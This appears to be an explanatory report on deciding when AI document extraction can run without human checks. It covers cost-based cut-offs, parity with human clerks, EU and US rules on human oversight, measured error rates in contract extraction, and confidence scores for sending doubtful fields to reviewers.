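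Applying the 1% limit to the average error rate of the accepted fields can let through individual fields that exceed it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) derives the best policy for accepting as many cases as possible at a fixed average error rate. The policy accepts cases from lowest to highest risk until the average reaches the target, so the last case accepted can be much riskier than the target. If the error probability rises evenly from zero along the ranking, an average of 1% puts the cut-off at 2%, and half of the accepted fields are above the 1% limit.

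With a target for the average error rate, a company can also end up checking fewer error-prone fields because the software got better at easy ones. If the error rate on easy fields falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the average falls, and the company can accept more error-prone fields unchecked and still meet its target, even though checking them is as valuable as before.

The cost rule uses the error rate of the fields nearest the cut-off between accepting and checking. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper, describes this rate as the slope of a curve that plots the share of errors against the share of rejected cases. The slope at any point equals the rejection threshold, so the first rejections remove many errors and later ones fewer. A company can roughly measure the slope by looking at the checked fields that came closest to being accepted. Checking 10,000 of these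 fields costs $2,000. If 100 are wrong, the checkers catch 80, which saves $2,000, and the cut-off is in the right place. If 300 are wrong, the company should send more fields to checkers, and if only 20 are wrong, it should send fewer.

Auditing such a batch also guards against bad estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For documents, that could mean a separate cut-off for each field type, even where the losses are the same.

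Some organizations can't put a price on an error. Franc and colleagues note that the cost-based approach is hard to use when errors and rejections have costs in different units. Lonkar recommends estimating in money only where there is evidence, and otherwise using severity classes and event counts. Such an organization can still set a maximum error rate or a number of fields to accept. But Franc and colleagues prove that these two approaches and the cost-based one lead to the same kind of policy, which accepts cases below some level of risk and rejects those above it. Every cut-off therefore implies a cost per error. If a check costs $0.20 and catches 80% of errors, a cut-off at 5% risk makes sense only if a wrong value costs about $5.

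*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, reports what share of fields its method can approve automatically while keeping the average error rate within 5%, 10% or 20%. At 10%, the share is 49% to 72%. On the assumptions above, a 10% cut-off suits a field whose errors cost $2.50, and allowing a 10% average usually means setting the cut-off higher than 10%. These targets are unsuitable for a payment system, and the paper itself classes a single misread account number as a critical error. They were used to show how well the method separates good values from bad on hard tests, where the models got only 52% to 64% of fields right.

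### "As good as the people it replaces"

A rival rule needs no prices. It lets the software work unchecked once it makes no more errors than the people who did the job before. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Clerks used to make errors at some rate, and the company accepted that rate.
2. On the same documents, counted in the same way, the software makes no more errors than the clerks did.
3. An error does the same harm whoever makes it.
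4. So the company has no reason to refuse from software what it accepted from clerks, and can drop the check.

Under this rule, a company can test the second premise by having clerks and software process the same documents, and it doesn't have to guess what an error costs. The rule also keeps people from demanding perfection from software when clerks don't come close to it. In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, for example, people working without AI did not reach 99% accuracy, so requiring 99% from the software would have set a higher standard than people met.

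The first premise is the weakest. A company that never measured its clerks' errors put up with them without judging whether they were tolerable. Error rates also differ so much between offices, as they did at the four West African sites described earlier, that the same software could fail the test at the best site and pass it easily at the worst, where the clerks' errors set a lower bar.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument compares the software with past error rates, while the company is choosing between the software alone and the software plus a check. Suppose clerks got 1% of account numbers wrong and the software gets 0.9% wrong. The software passes the parity test, but a check that catches 80% of errors would reduce its error rate to 0.18%. If a wrong number costs $500, each $0.20 check saves $3.60 on average, so dropping it would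 be a costly mistake. The parity test can also be too strict. Software that gets 0.8% of invoice totals wrong has nearly three times the error rate of a typist at 0.29%, the pooled figure from Garza and colleagues, but if each error costs $25, the same check would cost more than it saves.

The third premise has drawn two kinds of doubt. The first is that machine errors repeat. A tired clerk mistypes an occasional digit, whereas software that mistakes a customer number for an account number on one supplier's invoice will probably do so on every invoice with that layout. Jin and colleagues queried their models five times per document and found that many extraction errors were systematic, with the same wrong value each time. The reply is that repetition makes errors easier to find and cheaper to fix, since one complaint from the supplier exposes the fault and one correction to the system fixes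 it, while a clerk's scattered errors may never be noticed. This reply is good if someone investigates the first complaint, but it fails for fields that nobody outside the company sees, such as a cost code, where the same mistake can continue for years.

The other doubt is about who is responsible for mistakes. A clerk who makes one can be questioned and retrained, but when software makes one, the company can blame the vendor and the vendor can point to its contract. However, the supplier's claim was always against the company, not the clerk, and the company can make a named manager answerable for the system. Keeping a clerk just to take the blame is worse than having no check if the clerk is clicking through 2,000 screens a day and has no real chance of finding the errors. The doubt is more serious where the person affected is owed a reason, as with a refused loan or benefit, and there the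 law sometimes determines whether the company can drop the check.

Parity with the old process is more useful as a minimum requirement than as sufficient grounds for dropping human checks. Suppliers and applicants who had no say in the change can fairly expect the new process to be no worse for them than the old one. The cost rule does not ensure this because it counts only the company's own costs.

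### What the formula leaves out

Companies usually count only their own losses in *L*. Suppose a lender's software misreads an applicant's income, which costs the lender $25 in rework and costs the applicant $2,000 because a house purchase falls through. The tolerable error rate is 1% if *L* includes only the lender's loss, but about 0.012%, or one field in 8,000, if it includes both. The same formula works with other people's losses included, but the person filling in the spreadsheet has no incentive to include them.

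Rare, very large losses are hard to include in an estimate of the average loss, even for a company that tries. If, of every 100 payments sent to a wrong account, 99 bounce back at a cost of $30 each and one, of $500,000, is never recovered, the average loss is about $5,030. But a company that estimates the average from its last 50 incidents has a 61% chance of having seen no such loss, in which case it will use $30 and set its limit at 0.83% instead of 0.005%. Even a correct average is the wrong guide for a company that one such loss would bankrupt. The sensible precaution is to let the limit depend on the size of the payment, and to have a person check the account number on every payment above a certain amount, whatever the software's record.

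The formula also gives the thousandth error the same cost as the first. Spread evenly over a year, the 3,500 wrong values among the accepted fields in the example would come to about 67 a week, which an accounts team can handle. But if a large supplier redesigned its invoice and most of the errors came in the same fortnight, the team might pay hundreds of wrong amounts before anyone noticed. A yearly error rate doesn't prevent this, so a company should also limit how many errors one cause can produce before someone looks, for instance by checking the first few invoices in any new layout.

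Finally, checkers may not have time for every field above the limit. Lonkar's model includes their capacity as a maximum share of documents that people can review. He concludes that if no cut-off satisfies both the capacity and the error ceilings, the system isn't fit to run without people, and the organization must not loosen the ceilings after seeing the test results. When time is short, checkers should start with the fields where a check saves the most money. An account number with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, at $500 per error, should come before an invoice total with a 5% chance at $25.

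### Where the law requires a person

In some cases the law requires human involvement however low the error rate is. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. As enacted, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so a company that relies on an exception should check the current text.

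Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions, so it doesn't apply to reading a payslip. A bank can let software extract an applicant's salary without a check if a loan officer then makes a real decision, with the authority to approve or refuse the loan. If the software also refuses the loan, that is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies, even if the error rate is zero.

As of December 2026, the human oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Annex III includes university admissions, individuals' credit scores and eligibility for public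 benefits, but not the payment of suppliers' invoices.

Whether extraction software counts as high-risk depends on how its output is used. The law firm Freshfields lists turning unstructured data into structured data, and sorting documents into categories, among the narrow procedural tasks that the EU AI Act allows providers to exempt. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. On that reading, software that files students' transcripts in the right folder could be exempt, but software that feeds their grades into an admissions score probably could not. Under the draft, adding a human check is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category. A system that assesses only companies' creditworthiness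 falls outside that category.

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, and only remote biometric identification requires two people to verify each result separately. The article doesn't require anyone to compare every extracted value with the source document, so spot checks could be enough for low-risk fields.

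US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on faulty models, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. A bank's older extraction software may therefore fall under the guidance while the vision-language model that replaces it does not, but this doesn't justify checking the new model less. Banks also have their own controls. Jin and colleagues mention mandatory sample checks of processed items, including those the software approved, and auditors who expect a traceable reason for every automatic approval.

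## Error rates measured in contract extraction

The cost rule requires an error probability for each field. Published results for contracts range from near-perfect scores on party names to error rates above 70% on clauses that contain amounts. Some of this spread arises because certain fields are easier to find than others. A governing law, for example, is easier to find than the yearly value of a deal. Much of the rest comes from how strictly each study scored answers.

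### What the software has to find

A company with thousands of contracts usually wants a database showing each contract's parties, its start and end dates, whether it renews automatically, which state's or country's law governs it, and whether it caps liability (the amount one side can owe the other if something goes wrong). The governing law is usually stated in a single sentence, but the renewal deadline often isn't stated at all, so the software has to work it out.

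Suppose a contract takes effect on 1 March 2024, runs for three years and then renews for a year at a time unless one party gives 90 days' notice. The last day for notice is 30 November 2026. To calculate that date, the software needs the effective date, which the definitions may set as the date of the last signature, and the length of the term and the notice period, which may be in different sections. If a later amendment extends the first term to five years, the deadline moves to 30 November 2028. Software that reads only the original contract would copy every value correctly but give a deadline two years too early. Similarly, a liability cap may equal the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with the fees in a schedule at the back and the exceptions in another section.

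According to de la Roche's *Contract Intelligence* (2025), the legal AI company Harvey sorts its test questions by difficulty. Some answers appear word for word in the contract, others require a judgement about one term, and the hardest require connecting several terms. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) points out that amendments add to the difficulty because someone has to work them into the master contract.

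Fields are also rightly empty more often in contracts than in invoices. A blank invoice total looks wrong, but many contracts have no liability cap or renewal clause. In the test contracts that most academic studies use, about 70% of the questions have no matching clause. When software misses a clause and records "none", the entry looks the same as a correct one.

### The first tests

In 2018 LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, reported that its product spotted issues in five non-disclosure agreements with 94% accuracy, against an average of 85% for 20 lawyers. Five short, standardized documents are weak evidence of accuracy on a mixed portfolio, and LawGeex was testing its own product. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) reported in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* that language models matched or beat junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers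 at determining legal issues in contracts, judged against senior lawyers' answers. They worked for Onit, which also sells legal software.

Most academic tests of contract extraction use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, or CUAD (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It contains 510 contracts in which law students marked the passages that answer 41 questions, such as what the renewal term is or whether either side must keep insurance. The students had 70 to 100 hours of training, and three more annotators verified each of the 13,101 marked clauses. On average, the passages for one question make up about 0.25% of a contract. When the researchers set their best model, now long obsolete, to find 80% of the marked clauses, its precision was 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant.

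### Scores for each field

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), another study by Onit, has the most detailed recent figures by field. It tested six models, one of them Onit's own, on extracting 26 fields from 24 contracts in US company filings. At least two lawyers reviewed each contract, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 among the six models for some fields.

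| Field | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Governing law | 0.923 | 0.977 |
| Right to terminate without cause | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Effective date | 0.773 | 0.884 |
| Limits on liability | 0.684 | 0.933 |
| Type of renewal | 0.652 | 0.870 |
| Length of renewal term | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| Total contract value | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Annual contract value | 0.250 | 0.476 |

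Onit's model had the highest overall F1, at 0.842, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.820. This ranking deserves little weight, because the study gives no confidence intervals and used only 24 contracts, so a single contract can move a field's score by about four points. Five of the six models did worst on annual contract value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse only on payment frequency, which makes the ranking of fields more trustworthy than the ranking of models. Onit's own model was among the five, so the company had nothing to gain from that result.

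Some of the low scores probably result from the scoring method, which compared dates and amounts without first converting them to a standard format. A correct date written another way could therefore count as wrong unless the model also quoted the right passage. But the low-scoring fields are also the ones that often require a calculation, such as working out the annual cost when a contract states a monthly fee per user.

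People who check calculations can miss errors too. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025), a paper from the cloud storage company Box, includes an example in which a model reasons step by step to find the end date of a contract that ran for 50 days from 2 February 2024. The model answered 24 March, and the paper presents this as correct. But 2024 was a leap year, so 50 days after 2 February was 23 March.

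### Missed, invented and wrong clauses

An F1 score doesn't show whether a system failed to find a clause, reported one that wasn't there, or found the right clause and garbled it. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured the three errors separately, running four models on all 510 CUAD contracts, three times each.

| Model | Clause present, recorded as absent | Clause absent, recorded as present | Clause found, content judged wrong |
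|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 56.5% |

If 300 of 1,000 questions have an answer, which is close to the proportion in CUAD, Gemini 3 Flash would miss about 14 clauses and invent about 134. GPT-5.2 would miss about 35 and invent about 83. A company that has people check every reported clause might prefer Gemini 3 Flash, because a checker can quickly see that an invented clause has no basis in the text. Without that check, about 134 false entries would stay in the company's records. Llama 3.3 70B invented the fewest clauses and was the most accurate overall at deciding whether a clause was present (89.0%), but on questions about amounts, such as liability caps and minimum purchases, it missed 52.8% of the clauses that existed.

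The error rates in the last column look very high, especially for the clauses with the most money at stake. Among the clauses that were found, the content was wrong for 29% to 35% of dates and durations, 36% to 47% of names and governing law, and 65% to 74% of amounts and obligations. These figures depend heavily on the scoring. A single language model compared each answer with the passage marked in CUAD and had to reject the answer if either one contained an exception or condition that the other lacked. No lawyer checked the model's verdicts.

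The category of names and governing law contains the same three fields (document name, parties and governing law) on which the models in Onit's study averaged an F1 between 0.91 and 0.98. The contracts in both studies come from US company filings, and the models are of roughly the same generation, so most of the gap between the two studies' scores is probably due to what counts as a right answer. Onit asked for a short value, such as the name of a state, while Yadav and Gurugubelli asked for the whole passage with its qualifications. Onit's scores are more relevant to a company filling a database column. Yadav and Gurugubelli's harsher results are more relevant to a company that wants to know what an indemnity clause obliges it to do, although they probably overstate the problem.

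Two models with the same error rate can also make opposite kinds of errors. Of the clauses that GPT-5.2 got wrong, 21.0% contained a condition that the reference answer lacked, while 23.7% of Qwen3 32B's wrong clauses left a condition out. A missing condition is harder for a checker to notice than an added one because the clause still reads normally, as when a non-compete clause loses its 50-mile limit.

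*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,128 questions about CUAD's 102 test contracts. The best F1 was 0.644, from GPT-4.1 mini. An answer counted as correct only if it covered the whole marked passage, so leaving out the last line of a clause counted the same as giving no answer. The paper also reports F2, which gives recall more weight than F1 does. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-4.1 mini covered the whole passage for about 70% of the questions that had one. For about 7%, it wrongly replied that there was no related clause. (The paper's definition of that rate could mean a share of all questions, but one model's rate of 30.6% is higher than the share of questions that have an answer, so it is probably a share of those.) For the remaining 23%, the model returned text that was incomplete or came from the wrong place.

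A model that rarely misses clauses may still return text for many questions that have no answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported no clause only 1% of the time, but the same arithmetic implies that it returned text for about half of the questions that had no answer, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's F1 was around 0.9 for parties and governing law, but close to zero for uncapped liability and for the notice period needed to stop a renewal. Newer models have since replaced all of these and would probably do better.

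Yadav and Gurugubelli tested AI checking as a substitute for the human check. They had several copies of a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, challenge, defend and judge each of the model's extractions. On 120 contracts, invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but clauses with wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. The share of clauses missed fell from 15.8% to 14.4%. The copies could detect that a clause had no support in the contract, but they misread existing clauses in the same way as the original had. This was one run with one model, and a different model might be a better checker.

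### A hundred missed renewals

Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts, 2,000 of which renew automatically, and its software finds renewal clauses with 95% recall. The software misses 100 of these clauses and records "none" for each. If it also reports a renewal clause in 2% of the 8,000 contracts that have none, it produces 160 false positives. Overall, it classifies 97.4% of the contracts correctly.

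The company now has 2,060 contracts recorded as renewing and 7,940 recorded as "none". If people check every renewal clause the software reports, they will find the 160 inventions but none of the 100 omissions. A check that starts from the extracted value has a catch rate of zero for missed clauses, so dropping it would not let more of them through. Finding the omissions requires reading the contracts recorded as "none", and only one in 79 of those is wrong.

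Reading all 7,940 contracts would cost $119,100 if searching each one for a renewal clause takes 15 minutes at $60 an hour. Readers who catch 80% of the omissions would find 80 of them, at about $1,490 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on the loss from a missed renewal, as in the cost rule. If the company would have cancelled one in five of these contracts, and an unwanted year costs $20,000, a missed renewal costs $4,000 on average and the reading is worth paying for. If an unwanted year costs $2,000, the average loss is $400, which is less than the cost of finding the omission.

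It takes less work to start with a program that searches the contracts recorded as "none" for words such as "renew", "successive" and "extend", and sends only the matches to a reader. The search will miss a clause saying that the agreement "shall continue from year to year", and it will fail on badly scanned pages. But it works without relying on the model to interpret the contract, so its mistakes should differ from the model's.

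F1 doesn't show whether errors are missed renewals or invented ones. In the example, precision is 92.2% and recall is 95%, which gives an F1 of 0.936. Software that missed 240 renewals and invented none would have the same F1. In Onit's study, GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall F1 (0.779) but the highest recall (0.902), while Onit's own model had the highest F1 and a recall of 0.874. Onit emphasizes its model's precision, which matters if invented answers waste lawyers' time. A company worried about missed renewals would care more about recall.

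### Software against lawyers

Software's error rates should be compared with lawyers', since lawyers may miss clauses too. The most independent comparison is from February 2025, when the testing company Vals AI gave four legal AI products and a group of lawyers the same extraction tasks. Law firms supplied 30 questions about 29 documents, with 204 separate points to get right. The lawyers, recruited by an outsourcing firm, didn't know they were in a study. They scored 71.1%, and the products scored between 64.0% and 75.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so even the best product's lead over the lawyers could be due to chance.

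The products did well when the answer was a single clause in a short document. They often made mistakes when a question had several answers, because they stopped after the first relevant clause. One question asked for all text disclaiming warranties, and the document had such text in three places. Every product found at least one, but none found all three.

Vals AI used a language model to do the marking, and at least one of the vendors is its customer. It also let vendors withdraw before publication, which LexisNexis did after the report was written, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. The products have changed a great deal since, but Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* follow-up doesn't update the extraction scores because it covered legal research.

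Harvey's benchmark is much larger, with more than 4,000 data points, and it compares the software alone with lawyers using it. Contract lawyers hired by Harvey and Harvey's software answered the same questions, between 22 and 37 for each type of contract. De la Roche reports that lawyers working with the software routinely outscored either the lawyers or the software alone by 5% or more. If that is right, removing the lawyer would lower accuracy by at least several points. However, the article presents selected results, and Harvey has an interest in this result because it sells the software to lawyers.

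Harvey's answer key probably makes both the lawyers and the software look more accurate than they were. Harvey's staff compared the lawyers' answers with the software's and settled the disagreements. Where the two agreed, the staff checked only a sample, so a mistake that both had made could go into the key as the right answer.

According to the article, lawyers' mistakes were mostly isolated slips, such as swapping buyer and seller, while the software's errors followed patterns. Software that could identify a concept routinely got it right across many contracts. One pattern of failure involved side letters, which are short agreements that refer to terms in a main agreement. When the main agreement wasn't in the file, the models filled in plausible terms, while the lawyers noted that the information was missing. If errors do follow concepts, a company has good reason to decide field by field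 which checks to drop, and to keep checking any document that relies on another.

LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) is less helpful, despite its size, because it doesn't show how often the systems it compares were wrong. LegalOn compared its own product with other AI systems in 3,282 paired reviews, covering 21 guidelines such as whether a sponsor has at least 30 days to review a manuscript. A language model judged which review in each pair was better. LegalOn came first on every guideline, and on one lease guideline the judge preferred its review in 79% of comparisons. The reported percentages leave out ties. The judge also considered the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so a system could win most comparisons without giving more correct answers.

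The comparison was also uneven because the rival models received the whole contract and all the guidelines at once, while LegalOn's product, which runs on the same kind of general models, made about 21 separate checks. Part of its advantage may come from asking one question at a time, which any buyer could do. Onit's study and *LegalHalluLens* also asked for every field in one request, so their error rates may be higher than a more careful set-up would produce.

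LegalOn's list of common failures is still a good source of test cases. General models often confirmed that a clause existed without comparing its number with the limit. When a guideline had two conditions, they accepted a contract that met only one. They were also unreliable at detecting missing required statements.

### Why the rates may not carry over

Most of the contracts in the academic studies come from EDGAR, the database where US companies file documents with the securities regulator. Hendrycks and colleagues say that these contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general, so a company with simple supplier agreements might see fewer errors. But a private archive may contain crooked scans, handwritten changes and schedules filed elsewhere. Lincoln and colleagues leave amendments, order forms and schedules to future work. None of these studies reports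 an error rate for reading a master agreement together with its amendments, which a company must do to know its current renewal dates.

Onit also filtered its contracts, keeping only those between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) in which a preliminary extraction had found at least 22 of the 26 fields. This removed contracts that the preliminary extraction handled badly, along with most of those in which many fields are correctly empty. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a model invents clauses in contracts that contain few of the fields.

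Han and Jalagam give a rare comparison of extraction from public and private documents. With the same model and method, they got an F1 of 0.82 on CUAD, which is public, and 0.43 on a private set of leases. The drop can't all be due to the leases being private, since they asked for about eight fields on CUAD and more than 40 on the leases, and they had trained one component of their system on CUAD contracts. The model also dates from 2024. Still, a company that relied on the CUAD score would have greatly overestimated how well the system would do on the leases.

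Language models may also have been trained on the test data, since CUAD's contracts and answers have been online since 2021. The problem exists even for an older model trained specifically on CUAD. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, could not establish which contracts such a model had been trained on. Onit's test is better protected because its lawyers wrote new answers, although the contracts were public.

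Important clauses are often rare, and a test set may contain hardly any. Tekin found a renewal term in 26 of CUAD's 102 test contracts and a notice period for stopping a renewal in 16. Only one contract requires a company to deposit its source code with a third party, and none restricts price changes. The model Tekin tested never reported a source code clause, so it raised no false alarms on that question but missed the only real case.

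The model raised no false alarms on the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause, but Tekin calculates that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16.8%. By the same formula, a model that found the renewal clause in all 26 contracts could still miss up to about 13% of renewal clauses in other contracts. CUAD's test set is therefore too small to show that a system has the 95% recall assumed in the renewal example.

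Finally, the answer keys are open to dispute. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, leaves out CUAD partly because CUAD's marked answers vary from a few words to a whole paragraph, which makes it unclear how long a correct answer should be. Han and Jalagam found errors in CUAD's annotations when they read their models' reasoning. An answer can also differ from the key without being wrong. De la Roche describes a lease that the tenant could transfer only with the landlord's consent. The software answered that the contract required consent and notice, since asking for consent involves giving notice, but Harvey's key counted only "consent" as right.

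Matching rules also affect the measured error rate. When Tekin corrected the program that compared answers with the key, measured recall rose from 77.7% to 82.0% with no change in the model's output. A company can avoid most of these problems by testing on its own recent, unpublished contracts, with their amendments attached, and by deciding before the test whether "consent and notice" will count as a match for "consent".

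## Confidence scores and passing doubtful fields to people

A company can use error rates by field type to decide to trust governing-law clauses and check renewal dates, but not to find which of 10,000 renewal dates are wrong. For that, most systems attach a confidence score to each value, accept the value if its score is above a cut-off, and otherwise send it to a person. Researchers call this abstention, or selective prediction, because the system leaves some cases undecided. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener gave Chow's idea of rejecting doubtful cases its modern form, a trade-off between how many cases a system accepts and how many of those it gets wrong.

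Coverage is the share of fields accepted without a human check. Selective risk is the error rate among those fields:

coverage = accepted fields / all fields

selective risk = wrong accepted fields / accepted fields

The cheapest policy in the yearly bill accepted 700,000 of a million fields, and 3,500 of those were wrong, so its coverage was 70% and its selective risk was 0.5%.

### A risk-coverage table

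Few published tables show error rates close to what a payments team could accept. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) has one, for a system that the government of Bangladesh now uses to digitize handwritten land registers. Each index page holds a record number and a list of plot numbers. The team trained a small open model on about 41,000 of these pages and tested it on about 5,100 more, from 15 villages not in the training data. The model got every field right on 86.8% of the test pages. A page's confidence is the lowest probability that the model assigned to any token (here, one or a few characters) in its answer.

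| Cut-off | Coverage | Selective risk | Faulty pages held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 1.4% | 92.0% |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 1.0% | 95.4% |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 0.995 | 40.5% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At a cut-off of 0.99, the system accepts 2,702 pages, 19 of which contain an error. Lowering the cut-off to 0.98 adds about 500 pages, and lowering it to 0.95 adds about 530 more. At 0.95, the average error rate across all accepted pages is 1.4%, but it is roughly 4% in the last batch. The cost rule applies to the last batch, so a company with a 1% limit should not go down to 0.95, even if it could tolerate an average of 1.4%.

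The averages also hide differences between villages. At 0.99, more than 1% of the accepted pages were faulty in 5 of the 15 villages. However, three of those five had fewer than 60 accepted pages, so a single error was enough to exceed 1%.

People still look at every page, including accepted ones. For an accepted page, a reviewer does a quick check, seeing the values in large type beside the scan and confirming them with one key. A second person then approves the record. In a small timing study, operators using the quick check handled index pages 3.3 times as fast as they could type them, compared with 2.9 times for a full review. Most of the gain on index pages therefore came from having a draft to correct, and little from the routing. Routing mattered more on longer records, where the quick check was 4.7 times as fast as typing and the full review 1.9 times as fast.

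Coverage also falls when every field in a document must pass. The record number passed the 0.99 cut-off on 76.2% of pages and the plot list on 66.0%, but both passed on only 52.8%. If an invoice has ten fields and each passes 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 2.8% of invoices skip human checks. Doubtful fields tend to occur on the same pages, so the real share would be higher. Even so, a vendor's claim that its software accepts 70% of fields is a poor guide to how many invoices a clerk can skip.

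### Asking the model

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to output one, from 0 to 100, with each value it extracts. AUROC is the usual measure of how well such scores separate correct values from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

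Stated confidence performs poorly on this measure. In the OCBC bank study mentioned earlier, Jin and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74, and Kumar measured 0.692 for GPT-4o on invoices. The models nearly always state high confidence. On one payment document, Gemini gave the paying company as the billed customer with a stated confidence of 0.988, while another model gave the right name with 0.950. On a broadcast confirmation, Gemini reported the time printed in the footer as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 0.995.

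The way a model is asked to flag doubtful items makes some difference. In a test on tweets about disasters, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) got more reliable results from asking a model to score each item separately than from asking it to pick out a list for human review (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*).

Another approach is to show a model the extracted value and ask whether it is correct. MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues at ApplyBoard, an education technology company, tested this on job titles from résumés in *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They set the share of wrong titles at 5% to imitate real use. The model answered "true" for 94.9% of the correct titles and about 87% of the wrong ones. In a batch of 1,000 titles with 50 wrong, it would accept about 902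 correct titles and 44 wrong ones, so 4.6% of the accepted titles would be wrong, compared with 5% if every title were accepted. The check still scored an F1 of 0.951 because almost all the titles were correct.

MacDonald and colleagues then ignored the model's answer and trained a classifier on its internal state, the numbers it computes as it reads the last few tokens of the question. The classifier caught 98.8% of the wrong titles and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones. This result is less impressive than it looks because the wrong titles were all either blank or absent from the résumé, which makes them easy to detect, and the 5% test had only about 85 of them. The test did not include realistic mistakes, such as entering a job the applicant left ten years ago as the current one. The method also needs labelled examples and a model whose internal state the company can read, which rules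 out most commercial services.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes a value token by token and assigns each token a probability, which some services return. A high probability means the model was likely to write that text, but the value may still be wrong for the field. For example, a model that copies the net total into the gross total field may give every digit a probability close to 1.

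Munim and colleagues found that the usefulness of a field's confidence score depends heavily on how the token probabilities are combined. Using the lowest token probability in the field gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97. Using only the first token's probability gave 0.53 to 0.64 on the index pages, close to guessing, because a misread digit is often not the first. In a sample of 200 pages, 11 of the 12 wrong record numbers had a single misread digit.

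With GPT-4o on invoices, Kumar got only 0.705 from the average token probability. The kind of error probably explains more of the gap than averaging does, since averaging also worked well on the land records (0.927 for whole pages, against 0.946 for the lowest token probability). When a model trained on one script confuses two similar digits, it tends to give them lower probabilities. On an invoice with 55 possible fields, many errors come from reading the wrong text correctly, so the probabilities can stay high.

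Long values cause a different problem. The fuller land records include about 150 characters of text on the owners. Every token in that text reached 0.99 confidence on only 0.6% of pages, so nearly every such record needed a full review because of this one field.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A value seems safer if a model gives it five times out of five than if the model gives three different values. Checking for agreement in this way catches errors that vary between attempts but misses those the model makes every time, which Jin and colleagues found to be common. Their AUROCs for agreement across five attempts ranged from 0.54 to 0.73, no better than asking the model how confident it is, at five times the cost. Kumar did slightly better, with 0.744, but points out that five attempts allow only six different scores, which is too coarse for setting a strict cut-off.

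A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 members of a graduate computing course drew 50 answers to each of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Reading an invoice is much easier than answering those questions, and the model is from 2025, so there is no reason to expect a 48% error rate in an accounts department. But the same problem applies to document extraction, because repeating a question doesn't give the model any new information.

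### Agreement between two models

A second model might make different mistakes. How much it helps depends on how far the two models' errors overlap. If the models are wrong on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the fields, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated), the share on which both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose both models get 4% of a million fields wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1,600 fields, and comparing their outputs reveals the first model's other 38,400 errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are both wrong on about 13,100 fields. Some of those will still show up as disagreements, because the models can give different wrong values.

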